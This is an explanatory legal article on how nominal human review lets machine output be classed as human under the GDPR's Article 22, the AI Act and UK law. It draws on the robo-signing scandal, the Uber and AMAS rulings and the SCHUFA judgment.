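# Nominal human review and the legal status of machine output

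## How can human review change the legal status of machine output?

In human review of machine output, a person reads, approves, edits or signs something a computer system has produced, such as a decision on a benefit claim, a news article or a court document. Many legal rules treat the output differently after that. A decision may stop counting as automated, a text may no longer need an AI label, and a document may become the professional work of whoever signed it. Reclassification is this change of category from automated or AI-generated to human because a person took part. But reviews vary enormously. One official may spend an hour on a file while another clicks "confirm" several hundred times a day, and both can leave identical records.

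In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by legislation and explicit consent. Even when an exception applies, Palmiotto (2024) explains in *When Is a Decision Automated*, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome, and it must provide meaningful information about the logic involved. If a clerk in a benefits office confirms a refusal computed by a program, and that confirmation counts as human involvement, the decision is not "solely" automated and these particular duties no longer apply.

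The EU's AI Act requires disclosure when AI has generated a published text on a matter of public interest. It makes an exception for text that has undergone human review or editorial control and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. An editor's approval of an article that a language model wrote can therefore remove the disclosure requirement, even if the editor changes nothing.

A lawyer who signs a machine-generated brief adopts it as their own and takes on a duty to check its claims. In US federal courts, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into those claims, and a judge can sanction the lawyer if the brief cites an invented precedent.

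In each case the human review may be substantive or nominal. In *substantive review*, the content or case is examined by a competent person who has the information, time and authority to change the result, and uses them. *Nominal review* (also called token review or rubber-stamping) exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the output. A clerk who has full authority to overturn a refusal but never opens the file has carried out a nominal review. Agreement with the machine does little by itself to show that a review was nominal, since a reviewer can read a sound decision closely and rightly leave it unchanged.

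### Why organisations want the human category

An organisation whose output counts as human has fewer duties to explain itself and can publish without a label that might put readers off. It may also gain trust. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019), a law review article on automated decisions, notes that people often judge an adverse decision by visible signs of fair procedure. It predicts that companies and agencies will keep up an appearance of human involvement even where full automation is possible, because the absence of people alienates some users.

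The UK Home Office defended its visa "streaming" tool by classing the decisions as human. Between 2015 and 2020, the tool sorted applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor, and officers scrutinised the riskier groups more closely. Two civil society organisations challenged it as discriminatory. According to Palmiotto, the Home Office replied that it used the tool only to allocate applications, not to decide them. Systems are usually presented in this way as decision support, meaning tools that inform a person who then decides. The Home Office promised to stop using the tool before the case reached a hearing, so no court ruled on the argument.

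Organisations also have a financial reason to review nominally. Once a system is running, generating one more letter or brief costs almost nothing, but a person still has to read the whole text and look up what it relies on, and faster generation does not speed up that work. An organisation that reviews everything substantively therefore loses much of the saving that made automation attractive, while one that reviews nominally keeps the saving and still has its output treated as human work, as long as nobody looks closely.

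### Rules about origin, process and responsibility

How much a cursory review achieves depends on the kind of fact that a rule turns on.

Rules about origin depend on how a work was made. Copyright law's requirement of human authorship is one example, and a duty to label AI-generated text also starts from how the text was made. A cursory review of the finished work cannot change its origin, so in principle it has no effect under these rules. In practice it may have a large effect, because outsiders often cannot tell how a text was made, and an editor's name on it suggests that a person wrote it.

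Rules about process depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved. Regulators read Article 22 this way, but whether a cursory review is enough is disputed. The answer depends on what counts as "meaningful" and who has to prove it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018, under which the rule still covers machine decisions that a person routinely applies without influencing the result, and oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

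A cursory review is enough under rules about who is responsible for the output. A signature can bind people who never read the page, and they take the blame for errors that a careful reading would have caught. Whether the risk of blame makes anyone read more carefully depends a good deal on the chance of discovery.

Legal provisions often mix these elements. The AI Act's labelling duty depends on origin, while its exception requires both a process (review) and responsibility for publication. An affidavit, a written statement under oath, makes the signer answerable for its content, but the signer typically also swears to personal knowledge of the facts, which is a claim about process. Affidavits of this sort were at the centre of a well-documented American scandal over nominal review some years before modern AI.

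### The precedent of robo-signing

In 23 US states and jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court to foreclose on a home. An employee of the lender or its loan servicer (the company that collects the payments) often swore in an affidavit that the lender held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind on payments. Judges routinely decided these cases on the documents, without a trial, so they relied heavily on the affidavit.

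The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) insures many mortgages, and its Office of Inspector General investigated the five largest servicers of those loans. The office's report, *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), defined "robosigning" as signing documents automatically, without a due diligence review or verification of the facts.

The best-known signer was Jeffrey Stephan, a team leader at the servicer GMAC Mortgage. In a Florida case, he estimated that his team brought him about 10,000 documents a month (*Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, 2009). He agreed that he did not sign them from personal knowledge. His staff did not verify the information either, and relied on the outside lawyers who had supplied it. Six months later, in a Maine case, he gave a figure of 6,000 to 8,000 a month, or roughly 400 a day (*Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*,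 2010). He testified that he compared the main sums with a computer screen and looked at little else beyond the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He did not check for the exhibits or appear before the notary, although he knew that judges relied on what he signed.

Stephan put the time for one summary-judgment affidavit at five to ten minutes. This is hard to square with the volume. Four hundred documents in an eight-hour day leave 72 seconds for each, and at five minutes apiece 96 affidavits would fill the day. True, the 400 included deeds and mortgage assignments, which may have gone faster. (The HUD summary counts all 400 as affidavits, but the Maine testimony concerns documents of every kind.)

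Other servicers worked at a similar pace. At JPMorgan Chase, the managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month, according to the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell*. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) reports that some Wells Fargo employees admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day, and that most of the signers checked only that their own name was correct. Investigators found robo-signed affidavits in all 14 of the completed foreclosure files they examined there. The sample was small and not statistical, but interviews with 22 signers supported this finding.

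The Wells Fargo review also contains unusually direct evidence that checking slowed the work. A midlevel manager began a planned two-week trial in which she and her staff read and verified each affidavit before signing it, to show how many people the job needed. Within a few days the backlog had grown so large that upper management noticed, told her to stop, and sent the team back to signing without reading. Management already knew about the workload. In March 2008, after signers had complained about it, an email had cut the time for processing affidavits from between five and seven days to one or two.

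Some of the unread numbers were wrong. Investigators asked Chase to support the debts stated in 36 affidavits, and it could document only four, three of which were inaccurate. The other 32 could not be verified but were not necessarily wrong, since Chase's software had overwritten some account histories.

The deposition helped Nicolle Bradbury, the homeowner in the Maine case. According to Justia's summary of *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*, the trial court found that the mortgage company Fannie Mae had submitted an affidavit in bad faith. It dismissed the foreclosure complaint and ordered Fannie Mae to pay what Bradbury had spent on proving the bad faith. But Fannie Mae could file again, and the court declined to hold GMAC in contempt. A 2011 appeal left these rulings unchanged.

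In February 2012 the Department of Justice and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with the five servicers. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General, the settlement required signers to review the evidence themselves and have personal knowledge of what they swore to. It also barred servicers from paying employees by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

Foreclosure affidavits, though not AI output, drew much of their content from databases and outside law firms. They are a useful precedent because the standard was strict from the start, and an unread affidavit never satisfied a requirement of personal knowledge. Yet in the two years to September 2010, the five servicers collected more than $4.1 billion in federal insurance on 34,357 court-ordered foreclosures that had passed through these flawed processes. The signatures were accepted until borrowers' lawyers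 questioned the signers under oath.

### Apparent involvement and quasi-automation

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count a human as "in the loop" when a machine does the initial sorting of cases but a person has some meaningful influence over what happens in particular ones. They ask separately whether a person has such influence and whether a person appears to have it, which produces four combinations.

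| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| A person appears to be involved | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| No person appears to be involved | Faux automation | Full automation |

Nominal review is a form of *skeuomorphic humanity*. The term comes from design, where a skeuomorph is a feature kept as ornament after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. The ornament can also be a person. One of the article's examples is the clerk at a vehicle registration office who delivers a refusal but has no power to make an exception.

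The paper accepts that a human face can be useful, for instance when a hospital has to deliver a grave prognosis, but objects that the mismatch misleads people. Someone who believes that a person decided their case may look for chances to appeal to judgment that do not exist, and the public cannot properly debate whether it wants a field automated if it does not know that this has already happened. The paper also acknowledges that the table leaves out differences of degree, which are central to many disputes about review. For example, a reviewer with two minutes and partial information fits neither column well.

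*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019), a study of automated systems and human rights, treats human involvement as a matter of degree. Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for including humans as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated system. He suggests that this becomes more likely as operators have less time, training and support, have to adapt more to the system, and would bear more liability if it failed. He adds that operators need all the relevant information and the authority to change decisions, and that they should use that authority regularly.

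Wells Fargo's signers would do badly on most of these criteria. They had under a minute per document on the busiest days and no training before October 2010, and some held the title "vice president of loan documentation", which carried only the authority to sign. Regular disagreement is a less reliable criterion, because even a diligent reviewer will seldom overrule a system that is nearly always right.

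Wagner's argument centres on liability. Rules on automated decisions typically apply only when no human is in the loop, so a company can avoid them by having a person rubber-stamp the machine's output, and that person then becomes the one to blame. He describes border police who search passengers whom an algorithm has flagged. The officers formally make the decision, but Wagner believes that in practice they follow every lead, and they remain personally liable for mistakes while the software's developers do not. His evidence for this is fairly thin. It comes partly from conversations with knowledgeable people and partly from an EU border agency figure of 12 seconds for an ordinary decision on a traveller, which does not measure how officers handle algorithmic alerts. The legal point does not depend on this evidence, though. Wagner proposes extending the rules for full automation to quasi-automated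 systems, so that employers would gain nothing from using a human who lacks the time or qualifications to decide.

### Three senses of "how often"

How often a cursory review is enough can vary widely depending on whether the question is about the wording of rules, their official interpretation, or practice. Some rules may be worded so that any human step satisfies them, however brief. Regulators and courts may read more into a word like "review" than its plain meaning. In practice, organisations may get machine output classed as human after only nominal review because nobody checks. For example, a signature without knowledge never satisfied the wording of a foreclosure affidavit, and the Maine court rejected one once it had learned how Stephan worked. At Wells Fargo, however, such a signature had been enough in all 14 of the files that investigators opened.

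## When does human involvement take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR?

In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU, 2023) read Article 22 as applying only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations that point to a human reviewer are usually trying to show that the second condition is not met.

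### The conditions and what depends on them

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU interprets the word broadly, so it can include the result of a calculation. Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise. Examples are a cancelled contract, a refused benefit or a denial of entry to a country.

There is more dispute over which effects are "similarly significant". *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), a survey of cases for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the Amsterdam District Court saw no lasting effect when Uber's software locked drivers out of their accounts until they contacted the company. The same court thought that automatic fines and fare deductions by Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, were serious enough to qualify. However, the Dutch data protection authority has since found that temporary lockouts significantly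 affect drivers, who cannot earn anything through the app while it is blocked, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority, CNIL.

Although the article grants a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has objected. There are exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent, but legislation that permits automated decisions must itself lay down safeguards, and decisions under any of the exceptions generally may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

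Human intervention before a decision can take that decision outside Article 22, but it is also a safeguard that people can demand afterwards. If a nominal review beforehand passes as human involvement, the person affected can therefore lose the right to a real review later.

Human involvement can also deprive people of an explanation. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on that court's rulings, Metikoš (2023) calls this narrow reading understandable but argues that the GDPR's wording also supports a broader one. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had already granted a request for this information about a decision that was not solely automated. In February 2025 the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people who have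 this right can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

### What regulators expect of a reviewer

Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, known as WP251, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement", although a literal reading of "solely" would let any human step, however brief, take a decision outside it. The organisation should record in its data protection impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

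Under the guidelines, human involvement is sufficient if, for example, a person reviews what is in effect an automated recommendation and takes other factors into account in making the final decision. A reviewer who sees only a score and a "confirm" button would struggle to meet this standard, even if they thought hard about every case.

But the guidelines do not bind courts, and they do not specify how much influence the human reviewer must have. If an official has full authority to change decisions but does so once in a thousand cases, that involvement might or might not be enough to take the decisions outside Article 22.

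*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), is more specific. It first requires that the reviewer have the formal power to change the decision. A prison officer who carries out a parole decision but cannot alter it or the algorithmic risk prediction behind it, for example, does not count. Reviewers also need training in the subject and in the system's limits. Disputing an automated diagnosis, for instance, requires a health professional in the relevant specialty.

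The Spanish authority also says that an employer that has paid for an expensive system may discourage staff from questioning it, cap the number of outputs they can dispute, or leave them worse off for disputing outputs. Reviewers may defer to the machine even without such pressure. For these reasons, the authority recommends continuous checks on the review process and, in some cases, more than one reviewer.

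Its last criterion is means, including time. A person who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day would need to read about 21 pages a minute, which the authority considers generally unfeasible. Timing also matters, because a review that begins after someone has missed a flight cannot help them. The criteria come close to defining substantive review, but they contain no thresholds apart from the arithmetic in the reading example. Most of them concern whether a reviewer *could* change a result, and diligence is the main one that addresses whether reviewers do.

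### How SCHUFA moves the decision upstream

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. The Home Office used the same kind of decision-support argument to defend its visa tool.

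A German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the credit score was low. The CJEU held that, in those circumstances, producing the score is itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected a narrower reading, under which the company that calculated the score would have no duty to explain it and the lender would generally not have the information to do so.

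After *SCHUFA*, if a reviewer nearly always follows the machine's score, the decision is made when the score is produced, without human involvement, and the later review comes too late to change that. On the traditional view, the decision was made only when a person accepted or rejected the machine's recommendation.

A later reviewer can affect the classification only by not relying heavily on the score. If loan officers regularly approve people with low scores because of other evidence, the lender does not draw strongly on the score, and producing it is not a decision under Article 22. The classification then depends on how reviewers behave across many cases, and a signature on one file is weak evidence of that.

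The CJEU's ruling hardly discusses what counts as human involvement, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the CJEU adopted the German court's description of how strongly lenders relied on scores. The CJEU did not say whether a lender draws strongly on a score when low scores often, but not almost always, lead to refusal. It also did not say whether a loan officer draws strongly on the score if they read every application closely but still refuse 98% of low scorers because the score is accurate.

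Another uncertainty is whether the reasoning applies when one organisation both runs the system and employs the reviewer. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties: the applicant, the lender and SCHUFA. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the Hamburg regulator drew a wider lesson on the day of the judgment, comparing credit agencies to AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a public employment service that used its own scores.

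### Decisions made in several stages

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale point out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) that Article 22 is written as if each case had one decision at one moment, but many systems combine automated and manual steps and treat different people differently along the way.

Binns and Veale call attention to a kind of selective automation in which human input is adequate in general but absent for a subset of people. For example, an employer might receive 1,000 applications, use software to reject 900, and have recruiters carefully read the remaining 100. No person would have reviewed the 900 rejected applications, even though the employer could truthfully say that people choose everyone it hires, and a visitor would see a substantive review.

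They raise four further complications and doubt that courts or regulators can find clear and consistent answers for many realistic systems. First, it may be unclear which step is "the decision". Second, an early automated step may rule out some outcomes before any person is involved. Third, it may be unclear whether the significance of an effect depends on what might have happened to a person or only on what did happen. Fourth, focusing on the last step draws attention away from earlier ones that may matter more.

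Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's survey supports the last of these concerns. In every case they studied on this point, the authority or court looked at the final stage to decide whether the process was solely automated. *SCHUFA* corrects this where an early score largely determines the outcome, but it helps less with systems that only direct a reviewer's attention. For example, a tool that selects some visa applicants for closer scrutiny does not determine any single result, and an officer may examine each file properly, but the tool still affects who is likely to be refused.

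### Uber: a procedure without proof

Uber used software to detect possible fraud by drivers. When the software flagged a driver, Uber could block the account temporarily while a specialised risk team investigated. Uber's protocols required the team to examine other facts as well as the software's signal, and required two employees to agree before Uber closed an account permanently. Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed argued that these decisions were solely automated.

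In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court sided with Uber. It relied on the company's description of the investigation and of the unanimity rule, according to a summary by the Dutch law firm De Clercq, and concluded that there had been meaningful human intervention. (In April 2021 the same court did order Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. But this was a default judgment, without a defence from Uber, so it did not test the company's account of its reviews.)

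In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown its reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer on comparative law. The company's written procedure had not changed. The appeal judges wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference in these cases, and several facts were missing:

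- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, according to the law firm account in BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.
- Nothing showed that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.
- There were no examples or figures for other drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block, and whose cases it had then decided on the basis of that conversation, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports.
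- Uber had not made clear what qualifications its reviewers in Kraków had, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint.

(WageIndicator's summary ends by stating that every case involved meaningful human intervention. This contradicts both its own account of the reasoning and the other reports of the judgment.)

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. The court found this enough to make actual human intervention plausible, whether or not the interview had nearly changed anyone's mind.

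Uber lost because it could not show that its risk team had investigated cases thoroughly. The team may have done so in some cases, so the ruling does not prove that it rubber-stamped them all. An organisation that had kept notes of what its reviewers checked, whom they spoke to and how often they overruled the software would have been in a much better position. In October 2023 a court imposed a penalty of €584,000 on Uber for failing to comply with the appeal ruling, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions.

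### AMAS: instructions, training and monitoring

The Austrian Public Employment Service (AMS) began piloting its Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) at the end of 2018. The system estimated job seekers' chances of finding work from characteristics such as age, gender, education, health and work history, and sorted people into high, medium and low groups. Those in the low group could use 90 to 95% of support measures but not the expensive specialised training programmes. A counsellor made the final classification.

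The case lasted five years. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system from January 2021. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. According to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, it reasoned that counsellors made the decisions and that AMS had trained them to treat the result as one source among several. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set this judgment aside in light of *SCHUFA* and ordered a new assessment. Having a counsellor act last was no longer sufficient, because the calculated value might itself be the decision if counsellors relied on it heavily enough.

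On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. According to its reasoning, as quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, counsellors always interviewed the job seeker before making an assessment. AMS authorised, and sometimes required, them to depart from the calculated value. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Their training covered factors the system had no data on, such as a person's motivation, debts or housing problems. They also had to document any disagreement with job seekers about the assessment, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

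The data protection authority objected, citing expert reports, that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without exercising discretion. The court replied that there were "no indications" that counsellors would treat the value as decisive despite the guidelines and controls.

Almost all of this evidence concerns instructions, training and safeguards. The interviews come closest to showing how counsellors behaved, but they establish only that counsellors met people, and a counsellor could do that and still adopt the computed value afterwards. The monitoring could have shown more, because AMS tracked counsellors' corrections so that managers could step in when someone routinely accepted the system's results. Those records could be used to calculate an override rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers change or reject. Yet PPC Land's detailed account contains no such figure,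 and the court seems to have treated the existence of monitoring as reassuring in itself.

The court had no record of normal operation to measure because AMS never carried out its plan to make the system mandatory from January 2021. But the pilot had run for about two years before the ban was due to take effect, and records of corrections from that period would have been useful.

The two cases came out differently partly because AMS had better procedures. It gave every job seeker a conversation with the person who assessed them, whereas Uber could point to an interview with only one of the four drivers. The courts also treated gaps in the evidence differently. The Amsterdam court ruled against Uber partly because it lacked proof that reviewers had exercised influence, while the Vienna court counted it in AMS's favour that there were no signs counsellors would over-rely on the system. If courts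 generally adopted the Austrian approach, an organisation with good manuals could have its machine output treated as human decisions until someone produced evidence of rubber-stamping, which the person affected rarely has access to.

The Amsterdam approach fits the GDPR better. The CJEU noted in *SCHUFA* that organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance with the regulation's basic principles. It would be odd if they could claim that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 without having to substantiate that involvement.

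The Austrian litigation may not be over. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court ruled out an ordinary further appeal, but the data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary one.

### How often authorities reject a claimed human role

Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna gathered more than 70 cases and guidance documents issued up to April 2022, of which only 19 were court rulings. The material came from 18 European Economic Area countries, the UK (which has since replaced Article 22 with its own rules) and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor. Their section on "solely" automated processing describes six cases in which an organisation said that people took, or would take, the final decision.

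| Case | Human role that the organisation claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Amsterdam District Court, 2021 | Two employees had to agree to close an account | Accepted, then reversed for three of four drivers in 2023 |
| Gun licences, District Court of The Hague | A police chief weighed a computerised questionnaire with other information | Accepted |
| AMAS, Austrian Federal Administrative Court, 2020 | Counsellors decided on support | Accepted, set aside in 2023, accepted again in 2025 |
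| CaixaBank, Spanish authority, 2021 | Employees decided on prices and credit | Accepted |
| Grindr, Spanish authority, 2022 | Employees examined flagged content and accounts | Accepted |
| Exam monitoring, Portuguese authority, 2021 | Professors would decide whether to investigate cheating | Rejected |

At the time of the survey, organisations had succeeded in five of the six cases. The only rejection rested partly on a prediction, because the Portuguese university had not yet deployed the software. The authority expected that professors without clear guidance on interpreting the fraud scores would come to validate them routinely. It also found a breach of a different GDPR principle, so its decision did not rest only on its remarks about human involvement.

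Some cases in which human involvement took a decision outside Article 22 might be decided differently today. In the Dutch gun licence case, an applicant who failed the questionnaire would be refused unless there were clear reasons to doubt the result. The machine's answer was the default, and it might now count as the decision if police chiefs rarely departed from it. In the CaixaBank case, the Spanish authority was satisfied that employees used their own judgement, a finding that Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe as an outlier. The authority's later guidance would also require evidence about training, pressure and time.

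The survey finds that, in cases where human involvement took the decision outside Article 22, courts and authorities were persuaded mainly by how the review was organised: several people had to agree, a superior checked a written assessment, or staff had training and detailed guidelines. These are good signs, but an organisation can have all of them and still review nominally, for example if two employees who must agree both click "confirm" without assessing the case.

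The decisions that authorities found to be solely automated often had no human reviewer. Staff at French universities could not influence admission offers that an algorithm had generated, and the delivery company Foodinho assigned work to couriers by score. Foodinho's employees had set the algorithm's parameters, but the Italian authority gave this no weight because they had done so before the individual decisions were made.

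Five out of six is not a reliable success rate, because the sample is tiny, the legal systems and types of decision vary, and several of these cases would need fresh analysis after *SCHUFA*. There is also a strong selection effect, since a nominal review that nobody questions produces no ruling, while disputes reach authorities because somebody had the knowledge and resources to complain. Uber's drivers, for example, had a union behind them. The cases do suggest that, at least before 2023, a coherent description of human review was often enough, and that the outcome could change once a court asked for proof.

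Processing that falls outside Article 22 must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. In the same decision, the Spanish authority fined CaixaBank a total of €6 million for unclear information and invalid consent.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The largest Article 22 case so far also involves Uber. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and telling them too little about these decisions. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority concluded that Uber's systems had blocked some drivers temporarily over suspected fraud and others temporarily or permanently over low customer ratings.

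Despite its size, the fine does little to clarify how thorough a review has to be, because the Dutch authority, according to CNIL, found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Reuters journalist Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber disputes part of this. The company says that it never automated permanent deactivation and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also says that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and if it produces evidence of human review, judges may again have to decide whether that review was more than symbolic.

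Other recent cases mostly concern credit scores. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists a September 2025 Austrian decision that found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22, and a German ruling two months later that ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. The CJEU has not yet ruled on how much a reviewer must do, and the Dutch authority's consultation on guidance about meaningful human intervention cannot settle the question for the whole EU.

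### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to PPC Land, the proposal would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are permitted. It would also state that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. This matters most for the contract exception, which requires that the automated decision be "necessary". At present, a company relying on the exception can face the objection that an employee could have made the decision.

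The change would remove one reason for nominal review. A lender that could openly automate a loan decision would have less need for an employee to click "confirm", and the applicant would at least know that the decision was automated. But the change would not define human involvement. The duties attached to automated decisions would still depend on whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations that wanted to avoid those duties would still have a reason to use a token reviewer.

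Other parts of the package could affect whether anyone discovers nominal reviews. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the Omnibus would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their personal data to defend their rights at work.

In early 2026, a compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the proposed change to Article 22. The Council agreed its overall negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of the Parliament. The existing Article 22 remains in force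 until the Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

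## How do the United Kingdom and US jurisdictions define sufficient human involvement?

The UK has already made a change similar to the one the European Commission proposed for Article 22. Since 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*), UK organisations have been allowed to automate many significant decisions openly if they offer certain safeguards. California, New York City and Colorado have each written their own tests for when human involvement matters.

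An example helps to compare the two jurisdictions. A lender's program computes a refusal for a loan applicant. A clerk who has the power to change the result sees it on a screen and confirms it after 20 seconds, without opening the application file.

### The UK: from a ban to safeguards

Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that the UK kept after Brexit, used to match the EU's. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The UK statute now states a standard that EU regulators had to read into the word "solely". Parliament did not define "meaningful" and required only that anyone applying the test consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics,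 as in credit scoring.

Article 22B keeps a restriction for sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation may use such data in a solely automated significant decision only with explicit consent, or if a contract or law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. Organisations also may not automate significant decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", which are purposes the law has approved in advance. Otherwise they may automate these decisions if they comply with Article 22C, which requires them to tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

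Article 22D lets the government make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore use such regulations to classify the clerk's case either way.

*UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (Inside Privacy, 2026) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describing the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The reform weakens the incentive to claim that a human was involved. Under the old article, a lender that could not rely on one of the exceptions needed human involvement to make its decision lawful. Now, for ordinary data, human involvement only exempts it from having to provide the safeguards.

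Nominal review can still benefit an organisation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year. Reading every file for ten minutes would take about 1,670 hours. If the lender automated openly, and 3% of the refused applicants asked for human intervention that took half an hour each, it would spend 150 hours. Having a clerk confirm every refusal in 20 seconds would take about 56 hours, and the lender would not offer later intervention unless somebody successfully challenged the clerk's role. Under the reform, open automation takes much less staff time than substantive review, but nominal review may take less still. For decisions that use sensitive data, the old incentive to add a nominal reviewer remains largely intact, because a human role can still determine whether the decision is lawful.

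The same act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer in the clerk's position would pass this test, since having the opportunity is enough. For the police, the act uses the "meaningful" standard but lets them withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision themselves with meaningful human involvement. If that reconsideration is nominal, the person affected may have no chance to notice.

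### The Information Commissioner's draft criteria

On 31 March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles about automated decision-making (ADM). Its chapter on their scope, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision when doing so can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the decision.

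Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. An organisation that checks one refusal in 20 cannot count the other 19 as human decisions. The organisation must complete the review before it applies the decision, and should record what the reviewer did. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

The ICO's earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, focused on whether someone reviewed the decision before applying it and had discretion to change it. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *New ICO guidance on ADM* that the new draft guidance puts more weight on the reviewer's capacity.

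The lender's clerk has authority and acts in time, but would probably fail the requirement to consider the relevant data. If the screen shows the income, debts and payment history that the program used, though, the clerk might claim to have considered the data behind the decision without opening the file. But under the EU regulators' 2018 guidelines, a reviewer should consider *all* the relevant data, which could include a letter that the program never read, explaining a missed payment.

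In the ICO's example of sufficient involvement, an attendance system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The example does not specify how long the manager spent on the review, or whether managers ever decide against a warning.

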